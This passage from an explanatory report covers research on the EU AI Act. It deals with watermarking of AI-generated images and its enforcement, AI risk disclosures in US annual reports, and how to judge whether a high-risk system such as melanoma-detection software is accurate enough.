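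Large companies were the most likely to mark their images. Rijsbosch and colleagues suspect that this is partly out of self-interest, because many of these companies also run online platforms or train new models and don't want unmarked AI images filling their platforms or training data. This fits Kollnig's argument about incentives. Visible labels make a product less attractive, and among the end-to-end systems only Craiyon and Adobe's Firefly added them. Some smaller companies used the label to sell subscriptions by letting paying customers remove it.

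All nine systems with labels put them on every image. Labelling only deep fakes would require software that recognises them from the prompt, which could be difficult and expensive for a small company. Several large companies already screened prompts, but they did so to refuse requests such as the one for an image of Trump.

The study also found that marks are often lost when one company uses another's model. Most of the systems that named another developer's model used one from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, but many of them had no trace of the open-source watermark. None of the five models tested through Hugging Face's built-in tool, including two from Stability AI, produced marked images. Six other systems had the watermark, but their developers never mentioned it and may have copied it along with the model's code.

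### Limits of the measurements

The true number of systems that mark their images could be higher. Some companies may use undisclosed watermarks that the researchers had no way to detect. A few systems had no download button, and saving their images in another way may have removed metadata. With as few as two images per system, the researchers could also have missed a mark that appears only sometimes.

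The percentages count systems, so they don't show what share of AI-generated images carries a mark. ChatGPT counts the same as a little-known app, and Leonardo.Ai counts twice, once with its own model and once with models from Black Forest Labs. The results date from June 2025 at the latest, more than a year before the marking duty applied. The researchers did not set out to measure compliance, and their figures are most useful as a baseline for repeating the test now that the grace period is over.

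### Should model developers have the duty?

The marking duty often falls on small app companies, while a handful of model developers could meet it more easily. Many of the app companies are outside the EU. The researchers counted only three EU providers behind the 40 systems not on Hugging Face, though their appendix lists four, in Lithuania, Spain, France and Cyprus. The Act still applies to foreign providers that offer their systems in the EU, but regulators may struggle to enforce it against a small company abroad. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore suggest two ways to make model developers responsible.

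One proposal is to treat companies that offer ready-to-use APIs as providers of AI systems. The argument is that an API is a kind of interface, and that a model with an interface is a system. The model developer would then have to mark every image before it left the developer's servers. App companies could still remove the mark, but only deliberately. The proposal would not help with models that people download and run on their own computers.

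The European Commission did not adopt this proposal in its guidelines. It says that Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models, and it only encourages their developers to add marks. App companies may rely on marks that the model developer adds, but they must still show that these meet the legal standard. The guidelines come close to the proposal in one passage, where a company counts as a provider if its business customers can build its generative system into their own processes "without the need for modifications or additional components". Some image APIs might fit that description, but the case is much weaker if the customer still has to build the interface.

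The researchers also suggest classing the most advanced image models as general-purpose models with systemic risk. The AI Act requires developers of such models to assess and reduce those risks, and the Commission accepts that marking can be one of the measures "where appropriate". So the classification would not guarantee a watermark, though it would bring a range of other duties. It would also probably miss older models such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which were still among the most downloaded on Hugging Face. The API proposal is more direct because it would place the marking duty on the model developer.

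### The Code of Practice

The Commission has instead concentrated on how to mark content well. On 10 June 2026 it published a voluntary code for providers and deployers (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Providers that sign it commit to several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the Commission has confirmed the code as adequate, so signatories can use it to show that they comply. Companies that don't sign have to justify their own measures, for example by comparing them with the code.

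Few of the 50 systems in the Maastricht study would have come close to meeting this standard, since only five combined different kinds of marking. Gemini had both metadata and an invisible watermark, and four of the five systems with C2PA metadata also had a digital fingerprint.

Under the guidelines, the European Commission accepts less robust metadata as sufficient only in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system whose output can't leave the car. Providers must also make a means of detection available for every mark they use, so a secret watermark does not meet the requirement. This makes it more important for a small app company that the model developer supplies a working mark, but Article 50 does not require the developer to do so.

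### Is detectability the right goal?

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, argued that policymakers should build trust in the entire digital ecosystem instead of singling out AI-generated content. AI-generated illustrations can be accurate, and real photographs can mislead if they have false captions. In *The AI Act's AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep* (Lisinska and Castro, 2024), the think tank added that watermarking may not be feasible or effective for some types of media.

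It is also hard to draw conclusions from a missing mark until nearly all generators use marks that survive sharing. The digital rights group EFF points out that most images on the internet will have neither a watermark nor metadata proving they are authentic. If 500 of 1,000 images were AI-generated and 40% of those carried a readable mark, software would find 200 of them. The 800 remaining images would include 300 AI-generated ones, so an unmarked image would have a 37.5% chance of being AI-generated. If 90% of the AI-generated images carried a readable mark, that chance would fall to about 9%.

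Marking can still be useful before then, because a mark is good evidence that AI made or altered the image. Platforms can read marks automatically and tell their users. The Commission expects this to help very large platforms meet their duty under the Digital Services Act to deal with risks such as disinformation. Marking is also compatible with the broader goal of trust, since photographers can use C2PA's signed metadata to show where a real picture came from.

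None of this will stop someone determined to deceive. Rijsbosch and colleagues acknowledge that much of the technology is free and open source, and that generating images at home will become increasingly easy. Marking is more likely to work for images made by ordinary users of popular services, who have no particular reason to remove the mark.

A more practical problem is how to check whether a mark is good enough. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) warns that regulators can't verify compliance without shared tests of robustness, and that companies could use weak watermarks while claiming to comply. The Commission's guidelines require marks to withstand both common alterations and deliberate attacks, but don't set a minimum detection rate. The lab's tool can show whether an image contains a mark it recognises. To test robustness, a regulator would also have to crop,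 compress and otherwise alter the marked images, run the detectors again, and decide how many failures to accept.

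## The accuracy requirement and what companies disclose about AI risk

Researchers on the RegTech4AI project have also studied what companies write about the risks of AI, and what the AI Act means by requiring high-risk systems to be accurate enough.

### AI risks in annual reports

Public companies in the United States must file a yearly report, the 10-K form, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. One section describes the business and another lists the most significant risks to the company or its securities. False or incomplete statements can lead to fines, investor lawsuits or criminal charges. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 30,000 of these reports from over 7,000 companies, covering 2020 to 2024.

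The researchers searched the reports for keywords such as "machine learning" and "chatbot" and found about 110,000 matches. They checked 385 of these by hand, and only two had nothing to do with AI. The check couldn't show how many mentions the keywords had missed, so the results may be slightly too low.

The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% in the 2020 reports to 43% in the 2024 reports, with most of the increase after 2022. Only about a quarter mentioned AI in the description of their business. The researchers suggest that this gap may reflect the SEC's action against "AI-washing", in which companies exaggerate their use of AI.

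To find out which risks companies meant, the researchers labelled 444 sentences from the 2024 reports of 50 companies, including the ten largest technology firms. Legal risks averaged the most sentences per report, at 11, followed by competitive risks with eight. Risks to society averaged five sentences, mostly about cyberattacks and fraud by other people, or privacy and security problems from the company's own use of AI. None of the 50 companies mentioned job losses or environmental damage caused by AI.

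Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that many of the disclosures were vague and gave few details on what the company was doing about the risk. The big technology firms often blamed third parties for misusing AI and rarely acknowledged their own part in developing it. The researchers based this judgement on reading a small sample, as they had no systematic measure of boilerplate language. The companies' silence on job losses is weak evidence that they ignore the problem, because a 10-K only has to cover risks that matter to the company and its investors.

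The researchers want the SEC to issue more specific rules, as it did for cybersecurity. Earlier studies found that companies wrote more about cybersecurity after the SEC published guidance, but it is still disputed whether the quality improved.

### What "accuracy" means in the AI Act

Article 15(1) of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy", robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The Act doesn't specify what level is appropriate.

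In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) examine how a provider could decide whether its model is accurate enough. Their example is software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in pictures of moles. It would probably count as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an independent assessment before it goes on sale. The paper is a legal and technical analysis and doesn't test any products.

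In machine learning, accuracy is the share of a model's predictions that are correct. The AI Act uses the word more broadly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) explains that accuracy in the Act means how well a system performs the task it was designed for, and that "statistical accuracy" is one of several ways to measure this.

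Annex IV of the Act lists what providers must put in their technical documentation. They have to name the metrics they used and justify them for the system. They also have to state the accuracy they expect, both overall and for the specific persons or groups on whom the system will be used. In most cases providers assess their own compliance, so a regulator who checks a system later will depend heavily on this documentation.

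The researchers identify four decisions a provider has to make to claim that a system is accurate enough: which metrics to use, how to balance them against each other, which data are suitable for measuring them and what threshold to set. They call these "techno-normative choices" because each is a technical decision that also determines which errors and risks are acceptable.

### Selecting and balancing metrics

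Suppose a provider tests its software on 10,000 moles, of which 20 are melanomas. A program that always answers "benign" is right 9,980 times, so it is 99.8% accurate, but it finds no melanomas. System A finds 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 500 healthy moles. It is right 9,498 times, so its accuracy is 94.98%, lower than that of the program that finds no melanomas.

Two other metrics, recall and precision, show the difference. System A's recall is 90%, since it finds 18 of the 20 melanomas. Precision is the share of flagged moles that are melanomas. System A flags 518 moles to find those 18, so its precision is about 3.5%.

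Statistical accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, but a false alarm leads to an unnecessary examination and some anxiety, while a missed melanoma can be fatal. One solution is to count each missed melanoma as $U$ false alarms. The errors of the always-benign program then add up to $20U$, and those of System A to $2U + 500$. System A has the lower total only if $U$ is greater than about 28. The provider can't determine $U$ from the test data, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service is ethically controversial.

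Developers often combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ in a single number, the F-score:

$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

With $\beta = 1$, precision and recall have equal weight. A higher $\beta$ gives more weight to recall. We can see the effect by comparing System A with a System B that finds only 12 of the 20 melanomas but wrongly flags just 100 healthy moles.

| Metric | Always "benign" | System A | System B |
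|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found (of 20) | 0 | 18 | 12 |
| Healthy moles wrongly flagged | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 94.98% | 98.92% |
| Recall | 0% | 90% | 60% |
| Precision | undefined | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| $F_1$ | 0% | 6.7% | 18.2% |
| $F_2$ | 0% | 15.1% | 31.3% |
| Simple average of precision and recall | undefined | 46.7% | 35.4% |

System B has higher $F_1$ and $F_2$ scores than System A, although it misses eight melanomas and System A misses two. People usually describe $F_2$ as treating recall as twice as important as precision, but System A has the higher $F_\beta$ score only when $\beta$ is above about 5.9. System A has a much higher simple average of precision and recall.

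The researchers' main concern about combined metrics is that the effect of $\beta$ is not linear. Even a developer who knows how much more recall should matter will find it hard to choose the right value, and an auditor who sees only the final score will find it harder still to work out what the developer prioritised. The researchers therefore favour reporting each metric separately. Annex IV explicitly requires separate figures for groups of people but not for different metrics, though the researchers think the same reasoning may apply.

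### Measuring on representative data

A test score is only useful if the test data resembles the cases the system will handle in practice. Developers usually try to achieve this with stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of characteristics such as sex or diagnosis the same in the training and test data.

This becomes difficult when several characteristics matter at once. A test set can contain the right share of women and the right share of Black patients but very few Black women, and then the provider may not notice that the system works badly for them. One patient may also have several pictures in the dataset. Keeping them all on the same side of the split gives a better idea of how the system will perform on new patients, but makes it harder to balance characteristics of the pictures, such as the device that took them.

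Chance also plays a large role when the condition is rare. System A's recall of 90% comes from only 20 melanomas. The Wilson method, a standard way of calculating the uncertainty of a proportion $\hat p$ from $n$ cases, gives the interval

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. With $\hat p = 0.9$ and $n = 20$, the result is roughly 70% to 97%. In other words, the system might miss one melanoma in 30 or almost one in three. Testing on 200 melanomas and finding 180 would narrow the interval to about 85% to 93%, but at the same rate of disease that would take 100,000 moles.

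The figures for groups are even less certain. If four of the 20 melanomas were on dark skin and System A found three of them, the interval for that group would run from about 30% to 95%. If a provider documented only the 75%, the regulator would learn almost nothing about how well the system detects melanoma on dark skin. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recommend that providers also document how they chose the test data and estimated the uncertainty. The interval is valid only if the test pictures are a random sample of the cases the system will see, so even a narrow interval would not help if they came from a different kind of patient.

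### Setting the threshold

Finally, the provider must decide what score is good enough. An obvious approach is to compare the software with people who do the same job, but then the provider has to choose between the average dermatologist and the best one. If there are several metrics, it also has to decide whether the software must beat the dermatologist on all of them.

How accurate the software must be depends on how a hospital will use it. If it replaces yearly check-ups by a dermatologist for high-risk patients, the researchers argue it has to perform better than dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower level of accuracy may be enough. For an entirely new procedure, there may be nothing to compare it with, so the provider has to judge directly which harms are acceptable.

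The earlier choices also affect whether a system meets a required threshold. If the provider requires a recall of at least 85%, System A passes based on its measured recall of 90%, but fails if the lower end of the interval must be at least 85%.

### What harmonised standards can settle

The EU normally leaves technical details like these to harmonised standards, which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Once a standard is listed in the Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Companies may also show compliance in other ways.

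Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that a standard will specify an appropriate level of accuracy. European standards bodies usually avoid difficult value judgements. High-risk systems are also very diverse, and scientists have not agreed on acceptable error rates across fields. For the same reasons, existing international standards on software testing and machine learning mostly describe procedures. The researchers therefore expect the accuracy standard to set out how providers should select, measure and document metrics, leaving the value judgements to providers and ultimately to regulators.

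The Commission's request allows for more than that, because it covers metrics and "suitably defined levels" for certain kinds of system where this is justified. A standard could therefore set minimum scores for melanoma software, but there is little sign of one so far. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes the planned accuracy standard as "not specific to any particular sector", which fits the researchers' prediction. A separate standard on evaluating computer vision is in preparation, and the researchers expect such task-specific documents to avoid the value judgements too.

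The accuracy standard has also fallen behind. The paper refers to a draft called prEN 18229-2, which was to cover accuracy and robustness together. In February 2026 its working group was about to send a final version to the Commission, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), published by the European Trade Union Confederation. By July, however, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency. Accuracy is now a separate project, prEN 18229-4, which began on 4 August 2026 according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry. DIN, the German standards body, shows no draft for it yet. (Its entry for Part 2 still has the old title, above a summary that describes transparency.)

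The working group can presumably reuse its earlier text, and standards can be finished quickly. The draft standard on quality management failed its vote after a consultation that ended in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, but the final version was published by July.

### The new deadlines and the problem of enforcement

The paper also predates the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, so the paper's statement that fines could start in August 2027 is out of date. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, the rules will apply to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, from 2 December 2027, and to AI embedded in products from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review includes medical devices in the second group, so the later date applies to melanoma software.

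The Commission originally proposed linking the delay to readiness. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the final law sets fixed dates instead. The accuracy requirement will therefore apply on those dates even if the standard is not finished.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues acknowledge that a rule this open may be hard to enforce. EU product law is supposed to be precise enough for authorities to assess compliance even when no standard exists. The researchers worry that providers will rely on superficial tests, and that outsiders will lack the access and resources to challenge them. But they think the rule has to be open, because no single metric or threshold could suit every high-risk system.

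Their argument against a single accuracy threshold for all systems is convincing, but it is weaker against minimum accuracy levels for a specific use, such as melanoma software that replaces a dermatologist. The Act requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, though the researchers could not establish whether any are being developed.

Without such levels, a regulator can still act in the clearest cases. A provider that reported 99.8% accuracy and no other metric for melanoma software would struggle to justify that choice under Annex IV. The regulator would find it much harder to act against System A's provider if that provider had documented its choices well and concluded that 90% recall was enough, because there would be no agreed figure to compare it with. The researchers recommend better documentation and regulators with enough legal and technical expertise to question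 it.

### Accuracy for one person

Patients can't tell from figures for a whole group, even good ones, whether the software is reliable in their own case. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure reliability in individual cases. It is separate from the lab's paper, although Kristof Meding of the University of Tübingen co-wrote both.

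Predictive multiplicity means that developers can train many models that have similar overall accuracy but give different predictions in individual cases. If half of these models classify a mole as benign and the other half flag it, the patient's result depends on which model the provider happened to choose. The researchers argue that such models can't make a reliable prediction for that person.

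They start with the most accurate model available, $g_0$, and collect the set $\mathcal{R}$ of models whose accuracy is at most $\varepsilon$ lower. For a case $x$, let $n_1$ be the number of models in the set that answer yes and $n_0$ the number that answer no. The conflict ratio is

$$c(x) = \frac{\min(n_1, n_0)}{|\mathcal{R}|}$$

The conflict ratio is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they are evenly split. If 60 of 100 models flag a mole, the ratio is 0.4. The provider would give deployers a tool to calculate the ratio, and a person would look more closely at cases where it is high.

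Finding every good model is usually impossible, so Frohnapfel and colleagues train a limited number, varying both the settings and the training data. They tested this method on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. With 500 models, they found some disagreement for 48% of people, compared with 52% in an exhaustive search of over two million models. The method worked for simple decision trees, where an exhaustive search is possible, but it is harder to check for more complex models.

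The legal argument relies on the Act's references to accuracy for "specific persons". The full phrase in Annex IV is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could reply that figures for groups are enough. The researchers present their method as one possible way to comply, and acknowledge that asking deployers to use it goes beyond their current duties.

The method also depends on how the models are selected. In the Maastricht paper's experiments, Frohnapfel and colleagues admitted models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one. In the melanoma example, that rule would admit both System A and the program that always answers "benign". The researchers allow selection by recall or another metric instead, but the provider would then have to justify that metric. Agreement between models also doesn't prove that they are right. If the training data contains few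 melanomas on dark skin, all the models may miss the same melanoma, and the conflict ratio for that case will be zero.
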